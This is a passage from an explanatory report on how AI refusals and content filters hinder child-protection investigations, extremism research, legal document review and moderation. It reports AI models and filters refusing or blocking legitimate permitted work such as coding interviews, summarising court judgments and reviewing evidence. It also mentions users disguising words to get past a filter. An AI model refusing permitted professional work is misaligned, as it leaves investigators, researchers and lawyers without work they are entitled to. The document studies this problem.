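A service can reduce the gap somewhat by lowering the score at which it sends images to a reviewer. That would catch more abuse of Black children, but it would cause more false alarms for everyone and use up some of the reviewers' time that the new classifier saved. Better training data might be a more lasting solution, but OpenAI can't collect it alone because the images come from other organisations.

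ROOST notes that the classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children, and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. The lack of video testing matters, given the IWF's figures on AI-generated videos. A service could run the classifier on still frames from a video, but the published results might not hold for those frames.

ROOST and Rodriguez and colleagues both praise the model card warmly, but they are not fully independent of each other or of OpenAI. Camille François of ROOST co-wrote the review with four others, and ROOST worked with OpenAI to connect the classifier to Coop. These ties don't make their account of the figures wrong, and the review describes the racial gap bluntly. In its model card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent tests of CSAM detection systems. ROOST has started a research project, led by Rebecca Portnoff, on the accuracy of these tools.

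### Chat logs and case files

OpenAI is offering plugins, investigative tools and training to police units that work on child safety. According to Newsroom America, the first tool will help investigators review long chat logs and "legal process returns", the records that companies hand over in response to a warrant or other legal order. It will look for possible connections and build timelines, and each finding will link to its source. Language models are best suited to this kind of work. Access depends on the agency's authorisation and the programme's requirements.

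Suppose a messaging company gives a detective 40,000 messages between a suspect and several accounts. Some of the accounts may belong to the same child, and the suspect may use different names. The detective needs to know when each contact began, when the threats started and whether any child is still at risk. Reading everything could take weeks. A model could produce a first timeline much sooner, with each entry linked to the original message so the detective could check it.

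A missing entry is harder to notice. If the model declined to process the most explicit messages, or a filter removed them, the timeline could look complete but leave out the crime. The links would not reveal the gap, because they lead only to messages that the model included. The tool should list every message it failed to process, and an officer should read those first.

The tool also has to work around OpenAI's rule against sexual content involving minors, which applies even when the model transforms user-supplied text. OpenAI could give approved police units an exception, or the model could write a neutral entry, such as "explicit request, March 4", and link to the message without repeating it. A neutral entry would be enough for a timeline, but not if the conversation were in a language the detective couldn't read, since a court may need the exact words in translation.

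OpenAI's announcement describes what the first tool will do, but that description is not evidence of how well the tool works. A proper test would use closed cases in which officers had already built a timeline by hand. It would count the events the model missed, the events it invented, and the messages it refused to read. Invented connections would be especially dangerous because they could lead police to an innocent person.

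### Refusals and suspensions in child-protection work

There is very little public evidence of how often language models hinder this work. The rules described above make it likely that models sometimes refuse requests from investigators, hotlines and child-safety researchers, or that providers suspend their accounts, but detailed reports of such cases are hard to find.

The lack of public accounts has several possible explanations. Police rarely discuss their methods in public, and a hotline analyst who lost access after uploading abusive material would have good reason not to publicize it. Many professionals may also never send such material to a commercial chatbot. If so, the main drawback of the restrictions is that they deter professionals from trying to use a model for this work, which would not show up in a count of refusals.

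Some of OpenAI's newer measures could affect people who only ask questions. When someone tries to find abusive material, ChatGPT now interrupts with a warning, explains the consequences and points them towards help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the person's access for 24 hours, although specialist support stays available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

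A graduated response like this is better for someone flagged by mistake than an immediate ban. Still, a hotline analyst who asks what a new code word means, or a journalist who asks how offenders find each other, could lose the conversation and a day's access. How often this happens depends on how well ChatGPT distinguishes questions about offenders from requests made by them.

The same difficulty could spread to other products, because OpenAI suggests that developers consider blocking or refusing CSAM-related keywords and web addresses. This is easy to implement and may deter some people who are looking for abuse. But a keyword block responds to the words in a request regardless of its purpose, so it would also block investigators, who use those words routinely. A company that sells software to police or hotlines would need to leave the block out or apply it only to the public version of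 its product.

A child who tells a chatbot about being abused may use words that a filter treats as sexual content involving a minor. If the chatbot responds with a refusal or a warning meant for offenders, the child may not try again. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned guidance from the Tech Coalition, an industry group for child safety, on how AI systems should respond to such disclosures.

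Most of the organisations that could measure false refusals already hold the material. A police unit in OpenAI's programme could run the text of closed cases through the tool and count the messages for which it gave no answer. NCMEC could do the same with written reports from the public. Neither would have to publish the messages, only how many went unanswered and how many of those contained evidence of a crime.

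## What happens when researchers use these models to study extremism?

Few studies of extremism report how many texts a model refused to process. One of the clearest measurements comes from related research on survivors of gun violence, in which two small models refused 44% of requests on average.

### What researchers ask the models to do

Much of this work is coding, or tagging each text or passage with the themes it contains. *Is There a Language of Terrorists?* (Ebner, Kavanagh and Whitehouse, 2025) uses content analysis of fifteen manifestos to study identity fusion, a feeling of oneness with a group that can motivate violent self-sacrifice. Researchers writing for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) coded 850 Telegram posts to learn how white supremacists view generative AI.

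A language model can do some of this coding. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to help code accounts by people whose relatives had come to believe in the QAnon conspiracy theory. One prompt told the model to name the main theme of a group of posts, or to answer "Unsure" and give a reason if the theme was unclear. This design is sensible because a model that is allowed to express doubt should be less likely to produce an answer that looks like a refusal.

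Researchers also need translations and summaries. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), suggests that AI could rapidly summarise and translate violent extremist content from several platforms, so that practitioners notice new narratives sooner.

Historians and archivists also use models for transcription. *Large Language Models for Oral History Understanding* (2025) describes Transcription Pearl, a tool that transcribes handwritten archives in bulk. Transcription may be especially prone to blocking because the model has to repeat every word. For example, if a survivor describes being raped as a child, the transcript could be blocked under OpenAI's rule on sexual content involving minors.

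Filters also cause problems for research on propaganda. Microsoft's definition of high-severity hate includes text that radicalises people or recruits them to extremist causes, which is what many of these researchers collect. If a researcher sends Azure a whole manifesto, one passage could cause the filter to block the entire request, and losing one of fifteen manifestos would remove 7% of the sample. Sending the manifesto paragraph by paragraph would save most of the text, but the model would read each paragraph out of context, and the blocked paragraphs would probably be the most violent ones.

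### How well the models read extremist text

In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) searched for extremist writing in Dolma, a large public collection of English text for training language models. They ran four open-weight models on their own hardware and had each one check 200,000 randomly chosen documents against a definition of extremism. GPT-4o mini then rechecked every document that a model had flagged.

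The models' classifications differed widely. Under one definition, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 1,356 documents and Gemma 4 31B flagged 301. GPT-4o mini confirmed 286 of Llama's and 176 of Gemma's, so Gemma had fewer apparent false positives but also found fewer confirmed documents.

Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read 30 of the texts that both Gemma and GPT-4o mini had accepted. Only ten were extremist. Another six were hate speech without an extremist narrative, and four were news reports about extremism or terrorism. A study that relied on the models alone would have counted those news reports as propaganda. Five of the ten texts selected using the British government's definition were extremist, compared with two of the ten selected using a definition based on hostility between groups.

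None of the 30 texts contained jihadist propaganda. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that platforms remove it more strictly, or that Dolma draws on sources that contain little of it. Refusals are another possible explanation. The models had to answer "Yes" or "No", and if the software treated any other reply as "No", documents the models refused to classify would have disappeared from the results. The study doesn't report how many refusals occurred, so readers can't check this.

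Coded language is another difficulty. For *IYKYK* (2025), de Kock, Talat and colleagues collected 19.4 million posts, mostly in English, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront and the misogynist forum Incels. They asked seven open-weight models to decide which words were typical of each group. The best model, Llama 3.3, had an F1 score of 80.0 out of 100 for Incels and 64.4 for Stormfront.

The team also asked Llama 3.3 to define words that experts had confirmed as the groups' own slang. With only a general explanation of the task, it defined 44.7% of the Incels terms correctly. With fuller instructions and ten posts that used each word, it correctly defined 90.3% of the Incels terms and 73.5% of the Stormfront terms.

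Llama's mistakes could make violent posts look mild. In one Incels post, "roping" meant suicide and "going ER" meant committing mass murder of women, after the killer Elliot Rodger. Llama translated them as "forming romantic relationships" and "experiencing extreme emotional distress or rage". The researchers point out that developers commonly remove toxic language from training data, which may leave models less able to understand it. The removal is far from complete, though. Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that about one document in 2,000 in their Dolma sample contained extremist narratives or hate speech.

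Llama refused to define a word "in a small number of cases", out of 2,400 definitions in all. Most refusals came from the shortest prompt, which didn't mention the research purpose. This seems to conflict with Campbell and colleagues' finding that statements of authorisation made refusals more likely. But the longer prompts also named the forum and gave examples, so any of these additions could have reduced refusals.

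In the third study, *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment*, Acklin, Topping and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o assess a person from an anonymised English account of one real case. ChatGPT applied the TRAP-18, a checklist of 18 signs that someone may commit ideologically motivated violence, and agreed with two trained experts on all eight warning behaviours, such as direct threats.

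ChatGPT and the two experts agreed less on the ten background characteristics. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. ChatGPT scored 0.62 with one expert and 0.23 with the other, while the experts scored 0.58 with each other. ChatGPT rated every item without refusing, but a single case is weak evidence of how often refusals would occur in a larger study.

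### Measured refusals

The 44% figure comes from *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues, 2026), which studied interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence in the Washington, DC area. The researchers asked two open-weight Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, to list the themes in each excerpt. Refusal rates varied a lot across 118 experiments with different prompts and ways of dividing the text.

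The models' most common reason for refusing was that an account of a shooting was too graphic. They almost always refused excerpts containing the n-word, even when the speaker did not use it as an insult. The models also often refused passages about sex and race, which were among the main subjects of the original research. The refusals removed up to 65% of what some of the men had described, a loss the researchers call "narrative erasure".

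In experiments with more refusals, the models did not find noticeably fewer of the themes that human coders had identified. This is only partly reassuring, because a theme counted as found if it appeared anywhere in the output, so it could be counted even if the models had refused the accounts of half the men who raised it.

Both models are small and date from 2024, so a current frontier model may refuse far less. The team ran them locally, so no provider's filter could have caused the refusals.

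A model that labels a text may still refuse other tasks involving it. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested political requests on several models. Three of them labelled an item as non-mobilising (not calling for collective action) in 618 cases, but refused the corresponding request in 127 of those cases (20.6%). A researcher who tests only labelling could therefore be surprised when the same model declines to summarise or translate the texts.

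Refusals can be easy to count. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of bias in language models, used a simple filter to search replies for typical refusal phrases. A hand check of one set of 67 flagged replies confirmed 63 as refusals. The other four were full answers about North Korea that contained one of the phrases. All the confirmed refusals came from one model, Llama 3.1, so a comparison that scored only the content of replies would have missed part of that model's behaviour. A phrase search will miss many evasive answers, but it gives a minimum count with little effort.

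### Reports from historians and students

The evidence from people who study atrocities is mostly anecdotal. In *Adobe Acrobat AI won't answer my questions*, a post on Adobe's support forum, becalimae (2025) described trying to summarise a document about Latin America during the Cold War. The assistant responded that some of the content, questions or answers violated its user guidelines. Another forum member advised avoiding words such as "victims" and "dictatorship" in the question, which would not help if the document itself had triggered the filter.

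A journalist at The Forward found that an earlier version of Google's AI search gave AI answers to almost no questions about the Holocaust. One of the two summaries it produced described Auschwitz mainly as "a quarantine camp for Polish political prisoners".

A model can also agree to summarise a text but leave out the suffering it describes. *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust*, a press release from the publisher Taylor and Francis, describes a test by Jan Burzlaff, a historian at Cornell University. Burzlaff asked ChatGPT to summarise survivors' testimonies and found that it missed intimate and vital details. Safety training could contribute to this, but so could summarising itself, since any summary drops details and a model may keep only the facts that many testimonies share.

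These reports show what can go wrong but not how often. Counterterrorism organisations have paid more attention to the opposite error. According to DW, a July 2026 report by the watchdog Tech Against Terrorism measured how often models give would-be extremists useful information. The same kind of test could also measure how often models refuse researchers' requests.

### How refusals distort a sample

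Suppose a researcher compares 1,000 posts from each of two extremist groups. In group A, 300 posts call for violence, and in group B, 100 do. The model refuses to classify half of the violent posts and none of the others, and the researcher drops the refused posts from the study.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of violent posts | 30% | 10% |
| Posts left after refusals | 850 | 950 |
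| Violent posts among them | 150 | 50 |
| Share the study would report | 17.6% | 5.3% |

Both groups look less violent than they are, and the gap between them shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 12. The researcher could at least report a range. For group A, counting all 150 refused posts as non-violent gives 15%, and counting them all as violent gives 30%. The true figure must lie between the two if the model's other labels are correct.

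Something similar happened in *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), a study in which researchers asked several models to predict the emotions that pictures would cause in viewers. GPT-4.1 blocked sexually explicit pictures, and Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked those as well as pictures of corpses, mutilation and severe injuries. The researchers then re-evaluated every model on the reduced sets, which made the comparison fair but limited the results to the milder material. A researcher who used the same method on photographs of a massacre might have few pictures left to test.

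### When the model changes during a study

A hosted model or its filter can change without notice. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repeatedly asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to reproduce Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues. Overall refusal rates were low, between 1.2% and 3.9%. But in August 2025 GPT-4.1 began refusing far more passages related to Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing passages about medication abortion. OpenAI had not announced either change.

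A researcher who coded posts about the war in Gaza from July to September could have mistaken the August change for a change in the posts. Another team that repeated the study a year later might get a different result and have no way to find out why.

Filters can also become looser. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), an Azure customer reported that text the filter had blocked as high severity now passed with a low score, although the customer had changed no settings. One example was a harmless question in Korean about technology news, so the change may have corrected a mistake. This is a single complaint, but even a correction would make results from before and after it hard to compare.

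Small changes to a prompt can have a similar effect. Acklin and colleagues reworded one item in their guide to the TRAP-18 because ChatGPT had misread it. ChatGPT then changed its ratings of that item and of two others that the researchers had not reworded. One of those two, a history of criminal violence, went from absent to present. Researchers therefore need to save the exact prompt and every raw reply. They can also send the model the same few hundred texts at the start and end of a study to check whether it has changed.

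### Local models, other providers and hand coding

Running an open-weight model locally prevents silent updates, because the researcher keeps the same file. It also keeps sensitive material in-house, which is why Zhu and colleagues used university servers for their interviews. The main drawback is the hardware it requires. Nikolaev and Mattheis chose and compressed their models to fit on one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, or two with 40 GB each.

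Open models need not be less accurate. *ProBel* (2026) tested models on propaganda in general, not specifically terrorist propaganda. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for propaganda and non-propaganda, where 1 is perfect:

| System | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 0.672 | 0.437 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (open) | 0.439 | 0.683 |
| GPT-5 | 0.646 | 0.657 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.505 | 0.673 |
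| Random guessing | 0.499 | 0.470 |
| Model trained for the task | 0.763 | 0.735 |

The open model that did best in English and the one that did best in Arabic each slightly outperformed GPT-5 in that language, but did worse than random guessing in the other. A researcher with Arabic material who picked Qwen for its English score would get nearly worthless labels. Training a model for the task gave the best results in both languages, but it requires hand-labelled examples.

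Switching to another provider takes less work. GPT-4.1 accepted violent pictures that Gemini blocked, so it can recover some of the missing items. But the second provider also receives the data, and its model may have other gaps. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, the Chinese model Doubao refused to classify some political items but treated equally severe non-political ones differently. It would be a poor choice of second model for a study of political dissent in China.

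Hand coding avoids refusals but takes much longer. Acklin and colleagues' experts needed 2.5 to 3 hours for a case that ChatGPT rated in under two minutes. In the gun violence study, three people averaged 12 hours each on the interviews, while the models averaged 3.4 hours. The models produced about 3,000 different themes per experiment, compared with 41 from the human coders, and only about 10% of the models' themes matched a human one. Zhu and colleagues concluded that checking the output soon cancels out the time saved.

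The people who do this work also have to read the material. De Kock and colleagues employed only annotators who had plans in place to protect their mental health and personal safety. Researchers also risk losing access to the material. In *Examining Extremism Research Takedowns Online*, Zelin (2023) reported that since 2019 technology companies' filters had increasingly taken extremism researchers offline, including those who archive extremist material.

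A compromise is to have a model code the posts and people code only those it refuses. Out of 10,000 posts, people would have to read 120 to 390 at the refusal rates that Dai and colleagues measured, but 4,400 at a rate of 44%. The human coders should also label a random sample of the posts that the model answered. Otherwise people will have judged most of the violent posts and the model most of the mild ones, so a difference between violent and mild posts could reflect who coded them.

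## What happens when abhorrent material is legal evidence?

In a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other, which must find the relevant ones and hand them over. Lawyers call this discovery. The federal rules cover any document that bears on a claim or defence, unless it is privileged (a client's letter to a lawyer, for example) or the effort of producing it would be out of proportion to the case. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, cites one case in which the defendants gathered about 80 million pages, and another in which 322,524 documents cost $791,700 to handle from start to finish.

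Suppose former pupils sue a sports club because a coach sexually abused them, and they ask for every complaint the club received about him. The most important document may be a letter in which a mother repeats what her daughter told her. Azure's filter gives any reference to underage sex its highest severity rating, so it may well block this letter while letting through thousands of invoices and fixture lists.

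### How a language model reviews the documents

Older review software learns from lawyers' decisions on some documents and predicts how they would label the rest. With a language model, the lawyers instead write down what makes a document relevant, much as a platform writes a policy. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the review-software company Relativity, recommend that lawyers refine the prompt on a small sample, then compare the model's answers with human decisions on a random sample before running the model on the whole collection.

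Relativity's own product works this way. According to Relativity's *aiR for Review*, the software sends documents one at a time to an OpenAI model on Microsoft's Azure service, together with the lawyers' criteria. Relativity names GPT-4 Omni as the model, though it may have switched to a newer one since. Relativity's *Analyzing aiR Review results*, updated in September 2026, explains the scores:

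| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4 | Highly relevant, with strong, direct evidence |
| 3 | Relevant |
| 2 | Borderline |
| 1 | Not relevant |
| 0 | Highly not relevant, or no useful information |
| -1 | Error: the software could not analyse the document |

The model gives a reason and a counterargument for each score. For borderline and relevant documents, it is also expected to quote up to five passages that support the score. The quotations help a lawyer check the result quickly, but they also make relevant documents more likely than irrelevant ones to trigger an output filter.

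Relativity publishes nine error messages, and none mentions a content filter or a refusal. If the model refused in ordinary prose, the software would probably report that it could not parse the answer. A blocked prompt might appear as a general communication error. The list doesn't confirm either inference or show how often filters cause errors.

For six of the nine errors, Relativity suggests running the document again. Rerunning the mother's letter would probably not help if a filter had blocked it. Relativity warns that a document that keeps failing may have a permanent problem, and at that point somebody has to open it.

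Because errors are scored as -1, a lawyer who sets aside every document with a score below 2 would set aside the mother's letter along with the fixture lists. Relativity avoids this mistake in its own statistics by counting a document as a negative only if its score is at least 0.

The software writes summaries separately from the scores. If a summary fails, its field stays empty, but the document keeps its score and Relativity does not treat it as an error. A team that reads only the summaries could overlook a document that the model scored correctly.

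### Reports of blocked legal documents

Developers, lawyers and vendors have described blocks in other products. These are individual accounts, some from companies with something to sell, so nobody can use them to work out how often blocks occur.

Two undated posts on Google's developer forum concern the block reason PROHIBITED_CONTENT, which customers cannot adjust. In *PROHIBITED_CONTENT on legal report*, a user called AD1 wanted to summarise and index public EU court decisions with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of the decisions dealt with abuse, violence or sexual offences, and for some of the texts Gemini returned this code and no answer. The only reply suggested changing the safety settings.

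iber_technology, in *False-positive PROHIBITED_CONTENT block on legitimate legal-professional content*, runs a research service for Turkish lawyers. One query described a client's personal relationship as part of a defence against a fraud charge. According to the post, it involved no minors and no sexual content, yet Gemini blocked it. The reply again recommended the adjustable settings, although the post had already explained that they do not affect this block.

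Lawyers have had the same trouble with Adobe's document assistant as the reader who tried to summarise a history of Latin America. In *Do AI Assistant "user guidelines" make it useless for attorneys*, samcleve01 (2025) reported on January 2 that the assistant had refused several questions about a brief in a real criminal case involving guns and violence. The forum rejected the complaint until samcleve01 disguised the word "sexual". An Adobe community manager replied four days later that the safeguards sometimes lead to "overly cautious responses". In April, a state criminal defence attorney added that Adobe's support staff had refused to make an exception.

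In *Modified Content Filters / Managed Customer access*, posted on November 26, 2025, van Halen (2025) asked Microsoft how to get its content filters removed. Van Halen's company, CrimeOwl, uses language models to investigate crimes and cold cases. The company had repeatedly had trouble with the filters and was about to start on the Epstein documents, public records about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Van Halen predicted that the filters would block work on those documents but didn't report any blocks on them.

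A Microsoft moderator answered that some protections, including those against sexual content involving minors, apply to every customer. One suggestion was to mask explicit details before sending text to the model. Masking is poor advice for evidence because somebody would have to read the documents first, and the explicit details may be what makes them relevant.

Even records of industrial accidents can trigger a filter. *Azure AI Foundry Agent* (JDA, February 17, 2026) describes a search tool for a firm of forensic engineers. When staff searched for forklift cases, the accident descriptions triggered the violence filter and the search failed. A Microsoft moderator called this expected behaviour.

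Both Azure customers said they had already reduced the filter, JDA to "LOW" and van Halen to "lowest". But "low" is Azure's strictest threshold, so if either chose it by mistake, they made the problem worse. Neither moderator raised this possibility.

A vendor has given a similar warning to forensic clinicians, who assess people for courts. In *Why is my sensitive content getting blocked?*, Spencer explains that reports on sexual offences, child protection or graphic injuries sometimes lead to a refusal, a timeout or an answer that breaks off. Spencer's company, BastionGPT, builds on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and Spencer says that no company building on these models can fully remove their safeguards.

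Spencer advises clinicians to state their profession and purpose, ask for "objective, non-graphic language", and start a new chat if a request is blocked. Non-graphic language may suit a summary, but a court sometimes needs to know exactly what a person said or did.

### Tests on criminal judgments

Stating a legal purpose can also make models refuse more often. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (October 2026) reports this effect in small models that a court or law firm can run on its own computers. The models had to answer 1,000 harmless questions from OR-Bench and extract key information from 200 criminal judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court.

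The researchers put different introductions before the same tasks, including one adapted from prompts that a national supreme court uses and one that presented the user as a lawyer. The result agrees with Campbell and colleagues' finding that defenders who mentioned their authorisation were refused more often. It is also a reason to doubt Spencer's advice, although Spencer's customers use much larger models, which may respond differently.

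*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) presents a refusal benchmark built from more than 15,000 criminal rulings. Most rulings contain nothing that would trigger a refusal, so the researchers narrowed the material to 648 extracts and had three language models compare their severity. They kept the 100 most severe, of which 89% concern sexual content or minors and 11% concern physical violence.

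Choosing the extracts by their content was sensible, because choosing ones that a particular model had already refused would have biased the comparison against that model. But the refusal rate on these 100 extracts would be far higher than the rate across a court's ordinary work, so a court should not use it to predict how many of its files will fail.

One older study reports how often a content filter interfered with the processing of ordinary professional documents, though these were medical rather than legal. *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models* ran 200 emergency department notes through GPT-4 on Azure. The content filter prevented a usable answer for three of them (1.5%), and the researchers left those notes out. The rate could be much higher in a collection about sexual abuse and close to zero in a contract dispute.

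### What public defenders report

Public defenders represent people who cannot afford a lawyer, and they regularly handle evidence of violence. Between March and August 2025, Cheong, Liu and colleagues interviewed 14 people with experience of this work for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). The interviewees named cost, office rules, confidentiality and disappointing answers as the main obstacles to using AI. The published findings contain no mention of a refusal or a blocked document.

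This is weak evidence that refusals are rare, because ten of the 14 had never used AI for their work. Some could not have tried it on the most sensitive files, because prosecutors sometimes hand over unredacted records on condition that the defence does not put them into AI systems.

Twelve of the 14 were nonetheless eager to use AI to make sense of discovery material, especially long recordings from body cameras and phone calls. Cheong and colleagues recommend open models that run in the defender's own office, which would keep the evidence confidential. Such models would also avoid a provider's filter, but models of the same kind still refused in the Swiss test. An office that installs one should first try it on closed cases involving sexual violence.

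### How unread documents inflate recall

Lawyers check a review by having people label a random sample and comparing the labels with the model's. Relativity's *Setting up aiR for Review prompt criteria validation* gives a default sample of 1,000 documents and a default estimate that 25% of the collection is relevant. Suppose the sports club's lawyers use these defaults and the model fails on 50 documents, 40 of them relevant:

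| | Relevant | Not relevant | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |
| No score (-1) | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Scored | 210 | 740 | 950 |

Relativity's *Prompt Criteria validation statistics* calculates recall by dividing the number of relevant documents the model found by the number of relevant documents that received a score. If the model finds 189 of the 210 relevant documents it scores, its recall is 90%. This calculation excludes the 40 complaints without a score. If they were included, recall would be 75.6% (189 of 250).

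Relativity reports the failures separately as an error rate, which it explains with the question "How many documents aren't being read at all?" The error rate here is 5%. A lawyer who sees 90% recall and 5% errors might guess that the true recall is about 85%. That would be right if the errors were spread evenly, but they fall mainly on relevant documents, so the guess is almost ten points too high.

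People label every document in the sample, including those the model failed to score, so the lawyers can correct the figure by counting how many of the 50 are relevant. They can also have somebody read all the failed documents in the full collection. If the reader makes no mistakes, recall in the example rises to 91.6%.

In a collection of 100,000 documents with the same error rate, that would mean reading 5,000. At about $2.45 each, the average in the case with 322,524 documents, reading them would cost roughly $12,000. That seems a modest price for finding 4,000 relevant documents, but reading thousands of accounts of abuse is hard on the people who do it.

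Relativity's *Calculate accuracy*, which covers a related product that looks for privileged documents, tells customers to leave failed documents out of the accuracy figures and send them to an "exception workflow". This is reasonable as long as somebody completes the second step, but the accuracy figures will look the same if nobody does.

The worst mistake would be to exclude failed documents before drawing the sample, for example by sampling only documents that score 0 or more, because then the sample wouldn't even show the error rate. Ahmadia and colleagues advise lawyers to draw the final sample from the entire population of documents from which they will select what to hand over. In the sports club's case, that population has to include the documents with a score of -1.

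If failures are rare, a sample may contain too few to be informative. The lawyers can then open every failure in the collection instead of estimating, because the software lists them all.

### What lawyers have to certify

Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign each response to a discovery request. The signature certifies that the lawyer first made a reasonable inquiry, and a judge must impose a sanction if the certification breaks the rule without substantial justification.

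A reasonable inquiry may still miss documents. Ahmadia and colleagues cite research in which human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of relevant documents. A model that misses 10% could easily be an improvement. They also show how uncertain recall estimates can be when few documents are relevant. In one example, the estimate is 67%, but the plausible range is 41% to 83%.

So a recall of 75.6% would not by itself prove that the club's lawyers broke the rule. Leaving 5,000 documents unread would be harder to defend. The lawyers would have a list of those documents and could have opened any of them, so a judge might well ask why they signed before reading them.

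Court decisions give little guidance on this point. Ahmadia and colleagues write that federal courts have rarely explained what a successful search requires. They cite nine decisions, several from before lawyers used language models, and describe none as dealing with documents that a filter or model had blocked. In litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, the court ordered disclosure of recall but declined to set a minimum. In litigation over social media and teenagers, another court required "reasonable steps" to validate the review but did not specify them.

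An order to disclose recall would not have revealed the problem in the sports club's case, because the lawyers could truthfully have reported 90%. The other side would also need to ask what the error rate was and what happened to the documents counted as errors.

### What prosecutors have to disclose

Prosecutors in the United States have a constitutional duty to give the defence favourable evidence. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court held that withholding such evidence violates due process if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment, even if the prosecutor acted in good faith. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the Court made clear that the duty covers evidence that only the police know about.

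Software can cause a prosecutor to withhold evidence unintentionally. Suppose a phone contains a long, graphic conversation in which the victim of an assault names someone other than the defendant as the attacker. A filter blocks the conversation, the police tool leaves it out of its summary, and the prosecutor never sees it. The prosecutor acted in good faith, but if the conversation was material, the failure to disclose it could still lead a court to overturn the conviction.

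Britain has a comparable duty. Fisher's (2024) review of disclosure for the British government describes it as passing on information from the investigation that should help the defence argue its most compelling case. A block can also hurt the defence after the prosecution has disclosed everything, if the defence lawyer's own software drops the same conversation.

Meritt (2024), in *Streamlining sensitive content review*, makes a similar argument about a prosecutor who relies on AI summaries in a hate crime or assault case. Meritt warns of a serious risk of wrongful conviction if filters remove relevant content and nobody reads the original. The scenario is plausible, but Meritt writes for CaseMark, which sells summaries to lawyers and advertises that its product works without the usual filters.

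### What vendors do about blocks

According to Meritt, CaseMark went directly to the model companies and had the filters removed. CaseMark claims that it can now summarise sexual assault and hate crime evidence "without omissions or alterations". It also credits its product with helping a law firm win a $20 million verdict in a race discrimination case whose evidence included hate speech that models would normally block.

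The post, from September 2024, gives no refusal or error rates, and the verdict doesn't show how complete the summaries were. Even with a filter removed, the model itself can still refuse or soften what it reads. A law firm could test the claim by giving CaseMark a file that its lawyers know well and checking which events the summary omits.

According to the legal services company CDS, Relativity opted out of Microsoft's human review and abuse monitoring to keep clients' data confidential. Opting out probably also makes Microsoft less likely to suspend the account over a large collection of violent evidence, but it doesn't mean that the content filter is off.

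Microsoft has added a switch to Copilot Chat, its workplace assistant, that turns off protection against harmful content. Microsoft lists legal review, investigations, law enforcement and content moderation as reasons to use it. An employee can use the switch only if an administrator allows it, and only for one conversation at a time. The administrator's guide recommends giving the option to a small group of people who need it.

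This is more convenient than asking Microsoft to approve a change to Azure's filters, because the law firm decides who may use the switch. It also limits mistakes, since the protection comes back on with each new conversation. But a lawyer who forgets to turn the protection off could get an incomplete answer from the same files that produced a full one the day before.

Microsoft's two pages contradict each other about agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks in several steps. The page for users says the switch covers agents, while the guide for administrators says agents keep their default filters. A firm that wants an agent to search its case files should test it on a violent document before relying on it.

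According to both pages, the switch does not affect images. In an assault case, Copilot might therefore summarise a doctor's description of the injuries but still block the photographs attached to it.

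## Do models built for moderation avoid the problem?

Some vendors deal with refusals by getting a provider to remove its filters. Another option is a moderation model, which developers train to judge content rather than hold conversations. Many moderation models cannot refuse, because they can only return a label or a number. They can still return the wrong one, and some of their mistakes, like refusals, seem to come from reacting to how bluntly a text is worded.

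### Three designs, one post

Suppose a social network has this policy: "Do not compare people to animals because of their religion, ethnicity or refugee status. You may quote such language to condemn it." A refugee charity posts: "This came in the mail today: 'Refugees are vermin and should be driven out of this town.' We're staying." The policy permits the post.

A classifier with fixed categories applies its own policy instead of the network's. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one such model, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its standard prompt contains nine categories, and the model returns one of them along with a severity level: safe, controversial or unsafe. Hate speech falls under "Unethical Acts", which also covers insults, threats and extremism.

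A policy-reading model receives both the network's policy and the post. One such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, reasons through the policy in writing before it gives a verdict. In the version Mozilla.ai documents in *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the policy goes into the instructions at the start of the prompt, and the reply ends with VIOLATION or SAFE.

A decision model receives the policy as a question with a fixed set of permitted answers, and returns probabilities for those answers without generating text. In the Ukrainian news report *Нові моделі прийняття рішень ШІ можуть змінити модерацію контенту*, Сизов (2026) traces the current interest in these models to Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. OpenAI and Amazon soon released their own.

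The answers below are hypothetical, but each is in a format that the model really uses:

| Design | What the model receives | What it might return |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed categories (Qwen3Guard) | The post and the model's own categories | "Controversial", "Unethical Acts" |
| Policy-reading (gpt-oss-safeguard) | The network's policy and the post | A few sentences of reasoning, then SAFE |
| Decision model (CoPE-B-S1) | The policy as a question, two permitted answers and the post | 0.08 |

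A score of 0.08 here means the model gives an 8% probability to the answer "The content meets the policy criteria." The network chooses the score at which it acts.

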